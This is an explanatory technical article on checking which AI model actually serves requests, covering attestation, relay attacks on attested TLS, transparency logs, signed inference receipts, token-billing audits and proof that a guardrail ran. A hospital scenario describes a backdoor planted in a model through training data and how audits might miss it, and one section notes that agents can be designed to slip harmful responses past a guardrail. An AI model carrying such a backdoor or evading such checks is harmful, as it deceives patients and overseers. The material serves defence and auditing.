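The third bug was in the compiler that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for TPUs. Anthropic's models compute next-token probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler converted some of the operations to 32 bits. Different parts of the program could then identify different tokens as the most likely, and sometimes the best token was dropped. Anthropic had added a workaround in December 2024. In late August 2025, it rewrote the code that selects tokens and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens. The method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

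Attestation would not have caught this bug either, because the servers would have been running the code Anthropic had approved. An independent rebuild would have used the same compiler and produced the same fault. Anthropic switched to an exact method for finding the top tokens and standardised some other operations on 32-bit arithmetic. It also promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on the live service.

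Attestation could have helped customers check a different claim in the postmortem, that Anthropic never reduces model quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. Customers have to take Anthropic's word for it. With attested digests of the weights and settings, they could have checked whether Anthropic was using smaller weights at busy times, although that wouldn't have explained the bad answers.

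### A model altered before signing

Suppose an employee of the developer adds training examples that make the hospital's model recommend one manufacturer's drug whenever a record mentions a certain combination of symptoms. This is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. If the developer then signs the weights without noticing, every check described so far will pass, because the signature is genuine, the digest matches, and dm-verity ensures that the server loads the altered weights as signed.

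Imamura traces the underlying problem, that a digest identifies a program but not its behaviour, to a 2004 paper by Sadeghi and Stüble. Nvidia likewise treats signing and auditing as separate measures for its open-source models. Its audit is a targeted search for known backdoors and vulnerabilities in the inference code and the methods for saving models. Such a review could easily miss a behaviour learned from training data.

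A provenance record for training would help investigators find where an alteration came from. It would have to list the digests of the training data, the training code and the starting model, then record every later step, such as fine-tuning or quantization, and end with the digest of the signed weights. OMS has room for extra fields, but Maruseac and colleagues left adding training-data sources, model version and hardware to future work.

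The developer could write a false record, so outsiders need a way to check it. They can check ordinary software by rebuilding it and comparing the results, but retraining a large model would cost far too much and would rarely produce a bit-for-bit match. A TEE or an independent service would therefore have to produce and sign the record during training, much as SLSA's higher levels require of a build service.

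Even an accurate record wouldn't show that the data was harmless. If the employee's examples were in an approved data set, the record would list that data set correctly. If someone later discovered that the data set was poisoned, the hospital could use the record to find out whether its model was trained on it.

Someone also has to test the finished weights. Imamura proposes an auditing program that runs inside a TEE and signs a statement containing the digest of the tested file, the test settings and the results. The customer could compare that digest with the one from the running server without seeing the file. Imamura has so far tried this only on a Python script, using a tool that searches code for security flaws. The design can take weights as input, but fewer kinds of audit work on a finished file than on source code.

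According to Tinfoil, the think tank Pour Demain has shown that auditors can examine a large model in this way without receiving its weights. Pour Demain used a tool to inspect the internal workings of GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters, while the model ran on eight confidential GPUs. It measured an overhead of 33 to 38%.

A developer could run many audits and show customers only the good results, so Imamura recommends that customers specify in advance which tests they require. The hospital could ask for tests that compare drug recommendations across manufacturers. These tests would find the employee's backdoor only if one of the test records happened to contain the combination of symptoms that triggers it.

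## How a client checks the server and its answer

A valid attestation report and a matching weights digest show that the provider has an approved server running the right model, but not that the hospital's prompt went to that server.

### A relay attack, step by step

Suppose the provider runs the 16-bit model in a CVM and the 8-bit model on an ordinary server. The hospital's client asks for a report that contains its nonce and nothing else from the client or the connection.

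1. The client opens a TLS connection to the provider's address, which leads to the ordinary server, and sends the nonce.
2. The ordinary server sends the same nonce to the CVM, posing as a customer.
3. The CVM returns a genuine report containing the nonce.
4. The ordinary server forwards the report to the client.
5. The client finds a valid signature, a fresh nonce and the right measurement, so it sends a patient record.
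6. The ordinary server decrypts the record, and the 8-bit model summarises it.

An attestation report can be accurate but describe a different machine from the one the client is connected to. Preventing this requires channel binding, which *A Holistic Approach for Trustworthy Distributed Systems with WebAssembly and TEEs* (2023) describes as ensuring that the party on a secure connection is the one that went through attestation.

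*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a hard-to-notice version of the attack, in which the attacker reads the request, passes it to the genuine service and returns the genuine answer. The paper focuses on confidentiality. Substituting the model is easier, because the prompt never has to reach the genuine service.

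### Putting a key in the report

To stop the relay, the CVM can tie its own public key to the report, as Cohere's servers do. When a client sends a nonce, software in the CVM computes

$$b = H(\text{nonce} \parallel \text{public key})$$

and puts $b$ in the report's 64-byte data field. The client receives the public key along with the report, repeats the calculation and encrypts its prompt only to that key.

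If the ordinary server offers the client its own public key, the digest doesn't match. If it offers the CVM's key, the client accepts, but only the CVM can decrypt what the client sends.

The processor signs the 64 bytes without interpreting them, so the protection depends on the software that fills them in. If that software accepted any value from a caller, the ordinary server could get the CVM to attest to the ordinary server's key. Reviewers of the serving image therefore have to check this code too.

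*Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) proposed a widely copied version called RA-TLS. It puts the attestation evidence in the server's TLS certificate, the file a server presents at the start of a connection, so existing TLS software needs few changes.

### If the server's key leaks

A TLS 1.3 server uses its certificate key only to prove its identity. The encryption keys come from fresh random numbers. The client picks $x$ and sends $g^x$, the server picks $y$ and sends $g^y$, and both compute the shared secret $g^{xy}$. An eavesdropper sees $g^x$ and $g^y$ but has no practical way to compute the secret from them.

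An attacker who has stolen the certificate key can pick a new $y$, sign the exchange with that key and forward the CVM's report. The report still matches the certificate key, so the relay works again.

In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) used ProVerif, a program that searches protocols for attacks, to examine seven ways of tying a report to a connection during setup. Under a threat model that includes a leaked key, all seven allowed relay attacks. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-33697, with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. Affected products include Contrast, the Edgeless Systems product that checks container policies. The researchers recommend attesting after the connection is set up, and the vendor Privasys switched to this in September 2026.

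Researchers disagree about how easily the key could leak. *TEE Anchor* (2026) assumes that only a physical attack could extract it from the TEE. Sardar and colleagues reply that poor random numbers could make a key predictable, and cite some AMD Zen 5 processors that returned insufficiently random values while reporting success. They don't claim that anyone broke an attested connection this way. Van Lare (2026), whose company Anjuna sells an alternative, accepts the finding in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* but stresses that the fault is in the link between attestation and connection, not in the hardware. A provider can't exploit the flaw without the key, but the flaw is still a good reason not to rely on one key for months.

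Gu and colleagues' system, TLSLatch, ties each report to the server's fresh value $g^y$. A program on the client's machine lets only the opening message through until it has verified the report. An attacker with a stolen certificate key can't substitute their own $g^y$, because the report won't match it. Forwarding the CVM's $g^y$ doesn't help either, because the attacker doesn't know $y$. The software in the CVM attests only values it has detected a local connection sending, not values that callers supply.

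Attestation also can't replace the ordinary check of who runs the server. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) describes protocols that send attestation evidence in place of the usual certificate, which lets an attacker divert a client to a different server. That server could be a genuine CVM running the approved image in a building where the attacker can tamper with the hardware. The hospital's client should therefore check both the provider's certificate and the attestation report.

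### Where encryption has to end

The hospital's prompt normally passes through a gateway and a load balancer. If the encryption ends at the gateway, the gateway can send the prompt to any model and rewrite the answer, regardless of what the CVM's report contains. The encryption therefore has to end inside the CVM, and Gu and colleagues describe two ways to do this.

With TLS passthrough, the gateway forwards the encrypted connection without decrypting it. This is simple, but the gateway can't read which model the customer requested.

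In the other arrangement, the gateway terminates an outer TLS connection, and the prompt travels inside it under a second layer of encryption that only the CVM can remove. The gateway can check the customer's account and choose a server without seeing the prompt. Alibaba Cloud's confidential inference service works this way. The answer needs the same inner encryption on its way back, with authentication tags so that the client can detect changes. A gateway can still delay or drop messages in either arrangement.

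Load balancing complicates the check because each of the provider's forty servers may have its own key. If a client encrypts a request to one server's key, the load balancer can't usefully send it to another server. The client can instead encrypt the request to several servers it has checked, or it can check an attested router, like Tinfoil's, that then checks the servers. If the client accepted one server's report and then sent prompts to the whole group, servers it hadn't checked could receive them.

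### A public list of releases

The client also needs a trustworthy source for its reference values. If the provider sends them privately, it can build for the hospital alone an image that loads 8-bit weights, and send the matching measurement. The hospital's check then passes, and no other customer sees that image.

A transparency log makes a special build harder to hide. The log is a public, append-only record of releases in which anyone can detect a deletion or change. If the hospital's client accepts only measurements in the log, the provider has to list the build publicly before the client will use it. Other customers and researchers can then ask why it exists.

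This works only if everyone sees the same log. In a split-view attack, the hospital sees one set of log entries and everyone else sees another. The usual defence, described in transparency.dev's *Hardening Witnesses with Confidential Computing*, is for outside parties called witnesses to check that no entries have been changed or removed and countersign a summary of the log's current state. A client that requires these countersignatures will accept a private version of the log only if the witnesses have signed it too.

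Someone still has to inspect the log entries, because a malicious build in the log passes the client's check like any other. Tinfoil points out that auditing can happen later, since the code and measurements remain available. A later audit could show the hospital which summaries came from a bad build, but it couldn't undo a prescription based on one of them.

Closed-source software is harder to inspect. If the provider publishes only the compiled program, outsiders can confirm that its digest matches the log, but they have to work out what the program does from machine code. If the provider publishes only the digest, outsiders learn that a release exists but nothing about its behaviour. Even full publication has limits. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) treats transparency as a complement to attestation that doesn't by itself make software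 secure.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has built these checks into its phones and computers. When a request from Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features, is too large for the user's device, Private Cloud Compute (PCC), introduced in 2024, handles it. The original version runs on servers, called nodes, that use Apple's own chips. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how a request reaches a node.

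1. The device prepares a request containing the prompt, the desired model and the settings.
2. A load balancer offers a small set of nodes that are likely to be free. It doesn't know who the user is.
3. The device checks each node's certificate and compares its attested measurements with the releases in a public log.
4. The device encrypts the request so that only nodes that pass can read it. If a node's software isn't in the log, the device won't send it anything.
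5. A relay run by another company forwards the request, which hides the device's internet address from Apple.
6. One of the chosen nodes decrypts the request and answers it.

The gateways and load balancers along the way have no decryption keys. Hiding the user's identity mainly protects privacy, but it also helps integrity, because an attacker who controlled one node couldn't steer a particular person's requests to it.

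A node runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for that node, and it has no remote shell. Apple protects the model files against alteration the same way it protects the code.

Apple promises to publish every production software image within 90 days of logging it, or when the relevant update is available, whichever is sooner. A device may therefore trust a release for weeks before outsiders can examine it. Apple publishes the source code for only some security-critical parts. It also supplies a simulated node that researchers can run on a Mac and pays rewards for reports of serious flaws.

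Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes how a researcher used the simulated node to find a flaw in the program that prepares a server as it starts. An attacker could have used the flaw to write files with full administrator rights. Apple paid $150,000 for the report. The flaw was in Apple's genuine software, so a check against the log would not have revealed it.

Apple announced on 8 June 2026 that PCC would expand to Google's data centres, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026). Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says these servers use Intel TDX, Nvidia GPUs in confidential mode and Google's Titan security chip. Attestation of any component that could leak user data if compromised relies on at least two independent vendors, so one vendor's stolen key shouldn't be enough to fake it. Apple also keeps an append-only record of the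 hardware in the fleet. Google Cloud says the host machines run open-source software developed jointly with Apple.

At the time of the announcement, the Google version didn't yet have all these protections. Apple planned to add them gradually during a summer preview. Apple still decides which software its devices will accept on Google's machines.

Apple has also commissioned an audit of how it prepares PCC servers and lists it among its certifications. For the initial release of its own service, Private AI Compute, Google relied more heavily on an outside auditor's validation of the design and left deeper independent verification for later. A design audit can't show users which software is answering them today, whereas a PCC user's device checks that before each request.

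### Tinfoil's containers

Tinfoil's *Introducing Tinfoil Containers* (2026) describes how customers can run their own software in CVMs. The customer writes a configuration file that identifies a container image by its SHA-256 digest and lists the processors, memory, environment variables and secrets it needs. The customer then labels a version of the file with a Git tag. Each tag creates an entry in the public log run by Sigstore, the signing service also used for model signatures.

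The container runs in an AMD or Intel confidential virtual machine (CVM), with a confidential GPU if needed. A small program beside it terminates the TLS connection inside the protected memory.

Tinfoil's client libraries check the server's attestation report on every connection. They retrieve the Sigstore entry, compare its measurement with the one in the report, and check that the hardware is genuine. If either check fails, they refuse the connection. According to Tinfoil, an independent build machine at GitHub generates the entry, which makes it harder for Tinfoil to log one program and ship another.

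Private images and secrets could still weaken the check. Customers can use images from private registries, so the log may contain the digest of an image that outsiders can't download. Tinfoil also adds secrets while the container is running. If a customer stored a system prompt as a secret, the prompt could probably change without a new log entry.

The two designs divide the work differently.

| | Apple's PCC | Tinfoil's containers |
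|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The user's device, through software built in by Apple | The customer's application, through Tinfoil's client library |
| When | Before it sends a request | On every connection |
| What is public | Measurements, software images after a delay, and some source code | Log entries and the client verifier; the image and its source only if the customer publishes them |
| Whether outsiders can identify the model | Apple guards the model files but doesn't list the weights among the items it publishes | Only if the measured configuration includes a digest of the weights |

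Apple's check protects people who have never heard of attestation, but Apple wrote the server software, the client and the rules that connect them. Tinfoil's customers can read the client's code, but they have to build the client into their applications. If the hospital's staff used a website whose server sent requests to Tinfoil, that server would perform the check, and the hospital would have to trust the website.

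In Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), the user's device requests a model by name and gets evidence that the node runs software Apple has released, but the user can't compare the model's weights with a published copy. A pinned container image doesn't identify the weights either if the program downloads them later. Tinfoil's own inference service uses Modelwrap to identify them. The hospital could check its open-weight model with Modelwrap but not with PCC.

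### Signing each answer

An encrypted connection to a verified server assures the hospital that an answer is genuine, but the hospital can't prove this to anyone else later. Both ends of a TLS connection have the same encryption keys, so the hospital could have made up the transcript.

A signature solves this. The CVM creates a signing key pair and ties it to the attestation report just as it does its encryption key. For each answer, it then computes a signature such as

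$$\sigma = \text{Sign}_{sk}\big(H(\text{request}) \parallel H(\text{answer}) \parallel \text{configuration digest}\big)$$

where $sk$ is the private key, and the configuration digest covers the weights and settings. Anyone with the request, the answer and the report can check the signature. A regulator investigating a bad summary could confirm months later which attested process wrote it, if the hospital had stored all three.

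The signature has to cover the request as well as the answer. Otherwise the provider could answer a request about one patient's record with a signed summary of another's. Each request also needs a fresh random number, so that the provider can't return last week's signed answer to the same question.

Signatures can protect integrity even when encryption ends at a gateway. The gateway could read the exchange, but if it changed the prompt or shortened the answer, the hospital would detect it because the digests would no longer match. If the answer arrives word by word, the client can check a signature over the whole text only at the end, so software shouldn't carry out a tool call before then.

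0G (2026), a company that runs AI models on a network of independently owned machines, claims to sign every answer this way. Its press release describes CVMs with Intel TDX and Nvidia H100 or H200 GPUs, each with a signing key created inside the TEE and tied to the processor's and GPU's attestation reports. 0G doesn't specify in the release whether the signature covers the request, the weights or the settings. Customers still have to trust Intel, Nvidia and the software inside the CVM, although 0G claims that the service "replaces trust with mathematics".

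0G presents its signatures as proof that a response is authentic, which is different from being correct. If the hospital's 16-bit model leaves a penicillin allergy out of a summary, the server will still sign the summary, and the signature will be valid.

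## How inference logs are made traceable

Suppose a doctor finds out in March that a summary from the previous October left out a patient's penicillin allergy. The hospital wants to know whether the 16-bit model or a different one wrote the summary. The provider has updated its servers several times since October, so a new attestation report can't show which model wrote it. The hospital needs a record from October and a way to check that nobody has changed it since.

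The operator's administrators can edit an ordinary log file. In a traceable log, the server issues a signed record for every answer, called an inference receipt, that ties the answer to its request, model, settings and server. The receipts are then stored in a data structure that makes missing or altered entries detectable.

### One receipt for one summary

The receipt for the October summary might look like this, with the digests shortened.

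| Field | Example | What an auditor learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Counter | 48,213 | The receipt's position among those from this server |
| Time | 7 October 2026, 09:14:32.118 UTC | When the server finished the answer |
| Client's random number | `5d81…` | That the answer belongs to this request and not an earlier one |
| Salted prompt digest | `c07a…` | Which patient record the server received |
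| Salted answer digest | `1be4…` | Which summary it returned |
| Weights digest | `77d0…` | Whether it ran the 16-bit weights |
| Settings digest | `e29b…` | The tokenizer, system prompt, temperature, length limit and filters |
| Sampling seed | 8841207 | The starting point for the random choice of words |
| Image measurement | `a65f…` | Which serving image the server started |
| Attestation reference | `03c8…` | Which attestation report vouches for the signing key |
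| Signature | `f4d2…` | That the holder of the key signed all of the above |

Only the CVM holds the signing key, so the operator can't sign receipts. With 32-byte digests, a 48-byte measurement and a 64-byte signature, each receipt is about 312 bytes.

Published designs use similar fields. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026), a proposal for running models on local devices, has a separate entry for the quantization level. *EigenAI* (2026) also fixes the GPU type and driver version, because its operators have to reproduce an answer bit for bit from the same seed.

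The prompt and answer digests need a salt, a secret random value that goes into the hash with the text:

$$d = H(\text{salt} \parallel \text{text})$$

Without a salt, an intruder can sometimes recover the text behind a digest by guessing. Suppose an intruder knows everything in a patient's prompt except the diagnosis, which is one of 10,000 codes. The intruder could hash all 10,000 versions in a fraction of a second and see which digest appears in the log. A random 32-byte salt makes such guessing infeasible. The hospital's client sends the salts inside the encrypted request, and the hospital stores them with the patient's file so it can show them to an auditor later.

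### Checking the receipt in March

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a similar record for public agencies that assess grant applications with a secret model. It lists five checks that anyone with the record, the reference values and the chip maker's certificates can repeat. For the hospital, they would be:

1. The attestation report's signature leads back to the chip maker, and the receipt's signature matches the key in that report.
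2. The image measurement, weights digest and settings digest match the values approved for October.
3. The summary in the patient's file, hashed with its salt, matches the answer digest.
4. The original patient record, hashed with its salt, matches the prompt digest.
5. The time comes from a trusted authority and is earlier than the complaint.

If all five checks pass, the approved 16-bit model left out the allergy. If only the third fails, the stored summary isn't the one the server signed. That doesn't prove tampering, because an extra line break also changes the digest. The hospital's software therefore has to store the exact text it received.

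Someone also has to keep October's reference values and certificates, because the provider removes old values from the live check after an update. The fifth check uses an outside time because the host may supply the CVM's clock. The outside time also guards against later key theft, since someone who stole the chip's attestation key in January could produce a convincing receipt dated October but couldn't get an October timestamp for it from a trusted authority.

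### Linking the receipts

A signature protects each receipt from alteration but doesn't stop the operator from removing one. The server can link the receipts by keeping a running digest, as the processor does for the launch measurement:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \parallel r_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is receipt number $i$. Removing receipt 48,213 changes every later value in this hash chain.

A hash chain is only useful if someone outside the operator's control holds one of its values. Otherwise the operator can delete a receipt and recompute the rest of the chain, which takes about a second for a million receipts. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) says that its own log's protection depends on exporting the log's summary digests and preserving them elsewhere. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) raises the same problem with AWS CloudTrail, Amazon's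 activity log for cloud customers. CloudTrail publishes digests of its files, but customers still have to trust Amazon as the operator, so the digests don't help them in a dispute with Amazon.

A chain protects only the entries that the server wrote before a break-in. An intruder who controls the inference engine in the CVM can make it sign false receipts from then on, and those receipts will still fit into the chain.

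### Finding one receipt among a million

To check an old receipt against the chain's latest value, an auditor needs every receipt that came after it. For a receipt in the middle of a log with 1,048,576 entries, that means about 164 MB of other patients' receipts.

A Merkle tree reduces this to a few hundred bytes. It works like dm-verity's tree of digests over a disk, but it usually joins the digests in pairs until only one, the root, remains. In a log of eight receipts, an auditor who has receipt 3 can recompute the root with only three more digests:

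- the digest of receipt 4;
- the joint digest of receipts 1 and 2;
- the joint digest of receipts 5 to 8.

If the result equals the published root, receipt 3 is in the log. Each doubling of the log adds one digest to the proof, so a log of 1,048,576 ($2^{20}$) receipts needs 20 digests, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. A hospital that sent 3,000 requests a day would take almost a year to fill a log of that size.

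The server can use the same tree to prove that entries have only been added to the end of the log. *AQUAREUM* (2020) describes how Crosby and Wallach extended Merkle trees for this purpose. Given an old root and a new one, the server supplies a short set of digests from which anyone can recompute both. The results match the two roots only if the new log begins with exactly the entries of the old one. An auditor who kept last month's root can therefore check that nobody has rewritten last month's entries, without downloading them.

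### Deletion, truncation, rollback and split views

The operator can still try to interfere with the log in several ways.

| Attack | What the operator does | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Removes receipt 48,213 and recomputes the digests | A gap in the signed counters, and a mismatch with any earlier root that covered the receipt |
| Truncation | Removes everything after receipt 48,212 | A later receipt or root in someone else's hands |
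| Rollback | Restores yesterday's copy of the log and continues from there | Two different receipts with the same number, or a missing proof that the log has only grown |
| Split view | Shows the hospital one log and the regulator another | A comparison of the signed roots that each received |
| Omission | Answers a request without issuing a receipt | Nothing in the log |

A truncated log is still internally consistent, with no gap in its entry numbers, so an auditor can detect the truncation only by comparing the log with an outside record. The most recent entries are the most exposed. If the server publishes the log's root once an hour, the operator can delete up to the last hour of receipts without contradicting any published root.

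Rollback is hard for a CVM to detect because the host controls its disk and can restore an older copy. A CVM that reads its counter from disk at start-up can't tell last night's value from last week's, even if it encrypted and signed both. Either the counter has to be stored where the host can't reset it, such as in a security chip that only counts upwards, or an outside party has to keep a record of the latest value.

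A receipt log, like a public list of software releases, is vulnerable to split views, in which the operator shows different customers different versions of the log. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) explains how customers can detect this. The hospital's software exchanges roots with an outside monitor, and each asks the operator for proof that one root extends the other. If the operator can't provide it, the two signed roots are evidence against whoever holds the log's signing key. Keeping two copies of the log adds little protection if the same organisation runs both.

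Outside witnesses make the comparison routine. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) points out that even a log with an honest owner needs witnesses, because someone who stole its signing key could show a false log to selected victims without the owner noticing. In the paper's example, more than 3,000 witnesses check and sign each entry, and even 1,000 of them colluding couldn't get a second version accepted. A provider's receipt log would probably have far fewer witnesses, so their independence from the provider would matter more than their number.

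### Requests that never reach the log

A Merkle tree can prove that a receipt is in the log, but no data structure can guarantee that every request was logged. If the provider sends one request in ten to an ordinary server running the 8-bit model and doesn't record it, the remaining receipts still form a valid log that appears complete.

Counters can reveal missing receipts for requests that reach the CVM. The measured serving image can number each request in sequence before the engine starts processing it, and refuse to release an answer without a receipt. Discarding a receipt then leaves a gap in the sequence. But each counter covers only one server. If the provider has forty servers, the auditor needs to know about all forty sequences, because a missing sequence leaves no gap in the others.

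Receipts held by users cover more cases. If the hospital's client rejects every answer that arrives without a valid receipt, it will reject any answer from the ordinary server. It can also keep its receipts and later ask for proof that each one is in the log. If the hospital holds 1,000 receipts and only 997 are in the log, the hospital has three signed receipts whose absence the provider must explain.

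Witnesses make it harder for the provider to remove a receipt from the log after a complaint arrives. They don't stop the provider from leaving a receipt out in the first place, because they sign only what they are shown.

These measures don't help an outsider if the client and the provider both want to hide their exchange. For example, a hospital could hide a request from a regulator by agreeing with its provider not to log it and then discarding its own copy.

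### Auditing a token bill

Missing records are a harder problem when several companies handle a request. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, study billing for AI agents, which make many model calls for one user request. Their system, TokenProv, involves four parties: the user, the software that runs the agent (the harness), a broker that chooses where to send each call, and the provider that runs the model.

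In their example, a user authorises at most two calls to an expensive model. The harness could make a third call. The broker could bill for the expensive model while using a cheaper one, and the provider could overstate the number of tokens. The broker could also submit the first call's receipt twice and omit the second call's. Every receipt on that bill would be genuine and the total would add up, so an auditor who checked the receipts one by one would accept the bill.

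TokenProv prevents this in four steps.

1. The user signs an authorisation that lists the permitted providers and model digests and sets limits on calls and spending.
2. Whenever one party passes a call to the next, the sender signs a record of the call and the receiver countersigns it. Both keep a copy.
3. The provider signs a receipt with the token counts, the charge and digests that identify the call and the registered model.
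4. The auditor matches the countersigned records with the receipts one to one and recalculates the bill.

A party that holds a countersigned record can send it straight to the auditor, so the broker can't hide a call just by leaving it off the bill.

In the threat model, an attacker may control the harness, the broker and the providers at once and coordinate them. The user is honest and keeps the authorisation, the answer and the bill. Everyone trusts an append-only ledger that holds the final settlement. The guarantee covers only calls for which the auditor has authenticated evidence.

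In a test of TokenProv, a simulated attacker tried up to 16 manipulations in each of 100 attempts, always with valid signatures. A log that only signed each record accepted the first manipulation in every attempt, while TokenProv rejected all 1,600. A simpler log that also checked the handovers and the settlement did equally well, so most of the benefit in this test came from matching records across parties. TokenProv also rejected all 1,500 attempts to attach genuine evidence from one request to another.

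In tests with colluding parties, the auditor detected the collusion only when it had a conflicting record. When the broker and provider colluded, a record kept by the harness contradicted them, and the auditor rejected all 500 trials. The auditor accepted all 500 trials when the harness and broker hid a call and nobody submitted a conflicting record. It also accepted all 500 when the harness, broker and provider agreed on one false but consistent story.

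TokenProv added little to the time the models took. In tests of five models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on a server with eight Nvidia B300 GPUs, throughput was between 94.4% and 107.4% of the unprotected system's. TokenProv can't plausibly speed up a model, so the figures above 100% reflect variation on the shared GPUs. Recording a request with eight model calls delayed the answer by 54 to 66 milliseconds and produced about 140 KiB of evidence.

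The main tests behind these figures did not verify which model answered. The provider signed its own receipts, so it could have lied about the model and still produced valid signatures. The design offers two stronger options, a TEE or a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was correct without revealing its private inputs. The proofs that Du and colleagues measured check token charges and a digest of the request, but not the model's computation. Their TEE test ran the accounting outside the TEE and measured only the extra time to sign a receipt with an isolated key on a laptop, which was 0.229 milliseconds.

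Postponing proofs could still be useful for inference logs. The provider commits to the evidence when it issues the receipt and computes a proof only if an auditor asks for one. For eight calls, this cut the work before settlement from 1.20 seconds to 8.65 milliseconds. An audited request took about the same total work as before, so the saving depends on auditing only a few requests.

### Proof that a safety filter ran

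Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, apply receipts to a different claim. An AI agent's developer says that a guardrail, a program that checks the agent's inputs and outputs, approved every response. Users can't check this, and the developer wants to keep the agent's instructions secret.

The researchers put an open-source guardrail in a wrapper program and run it in a TEE. The TEE measures the wrapper, which then loads the developer's private agent and controls its inputs and outputs. For each response, the wrapper requests a new attestation document containing

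$$d = H(\text{input}, \text{response}).$$

A user recomputes this digest and compares the measurement with that of the public code. The attacker in this design is the developer, who may skip or alter the guardrail. Users have to trust Amazon because the test system ran on AWS Nitro Enclaves, a TEE that relies on Amazon's hypervisor.

In simulated tampering, the checks caught all 10 changes to the guardrail's code, all 100 to the attestation document and all 100 to the response. Creating a document took about 98 milliseconds, and checking one took 5 milliseconds. Running the guardrail and agent in the TEE made them 25 to 38% slower. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary machine that could run the agent, mainly because the enclave has to hold all its software in memory.

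Jin and colleagues warn against presenting their proof as proof of safety. The guardrail can be wrong. In their tests, Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies harmful text, recognised only 54% of the unsafe examples. A malicious developer can also study the public code and design an agent whose harmful responses get past the guardrail. A security flaw in the wrapper could let the private agent bypass the guardrail entirely, so they suggest accepting only text instructions from the developer, not executable code.

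The document also cannot prove which model answered, only that the wrapper contacted a particular outside service. The agent used GPT-5.1 through one such service, and the guardrail used Llama Guard 3 through OpenRouter, which resells many providers' models. A provider could substitute a weaker safety model, and the proof would still pass. Jin and colleagues leave it to the user to decide whether to trust the outside services.

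### Keeping evidence without keeping patient records

A complete log of the hospital's prompts and summaries would be a second copy of its patient files and would attract thieves. Apple designed Private Cloud Compute to delete a user's data after returning the answer. That protects the user, but an auditor can't reconstruct a disputed answer because the service has kept no data from it.

Confidential hardware doesn't resolve the conflict. NVIDIA gives the data owner control over what the service may log and how long it keeps those logs, and expects the platform's own logs to exclude sensitive content. But it also says its design doesn't protect against logging by the application. An approved inference engine that writes every prompt to an unprotected file still passes attestation, even though it exposes the prompts. Reviewers of the serving image therefore have to check what it logs.

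The hospital has three main options.

| | Full text | Digests only | Encrypted text plus digests |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the log lets an auditor check | The configuration, the prompt and the answer | The configuration, and any text that someone else supplies | The same as full text, once a key holder opens the entry |
| Who can read patient data in the log | Anyone with access to it | Nobody, if the salts stay secret | Whoever holds the key |
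| Main weakness | One leak exposes every patient | The hospital may lose or withhold its copy | Somebody may lose or steal the key |

In *EigenAI*, the operator encrypts the request and output to the application's public key and publishes the result with a signed receipt. The operator could encrypt meaningless data instead, and nobody would notice until the key holder decrypted the entry and compared it with the digests. If measured software inside a CVM did the encrypting, a verifier could rule this out in advance.

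With a Merkle tree, the hospital can give a regulator one receipt, its text and salts, and a proof of 20 digests, without showing any other patient's data. Publishing the full log of digests would still reveal how busy the hospital was through the times and counters, and a receipt at three in the morning might point to a particular emergency. The hospital can avoid this by publishing only the roots.

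Digests in the provider's log are probably enough for the hospital, because it can store the prompts and salts with the patient files it already keeps. Encrypted text suits a regulator that doesn't trust the hospital to keep its copy, provided the regulator or another outsider holds a key.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has rules on logs for high-risk AI systems. These are systems for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometrics, employment, education and access to essential services, and AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

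Article 12 requires high-risk systems to technically allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and to monitor it in use. The article sets a detailed minimum only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

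Article 19 of the EU AI Act, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep logs, and the European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the matching duty for deployers, the organisations that use a system. Each must keep the automatically generated logs that it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

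The Act defines a "provider" as the party that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. If the hospital bought a finished summarising product, the provider would be the product's maker, which might not be the company that hosts the model. The hospital would be the deployer and would have to keep only the logs it controls, so it might have no duty to keep receipts that exist only on the hosting company's servers.

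These rules don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for the Annex I products. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives the same dates. The Annex III date had been 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas adds that if at least one unit of a system's type and model is lawfully on the market before the relevant date, further units are exempt from the new obligations as long as the design doesn't change significantly.

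Whether the hospital's tool counts as high-risk depends on its purpose. A tool that sorts emergency patients by urgency falls under Annex III. Summarising software could fall under Annex I if it counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. A tool that only shortens records for office staff may fall under neither.

None of the three articles mentions signatures, digests or any other way to detect tampering with a log, so a text file that an administrator can edit could satisfy their wording. They also don't generally require logs to contain the full prompt and answer. But a log that contains only digests might fall short of Article 12, because an auditor can't tell from a digest that a summary left out an allergy.

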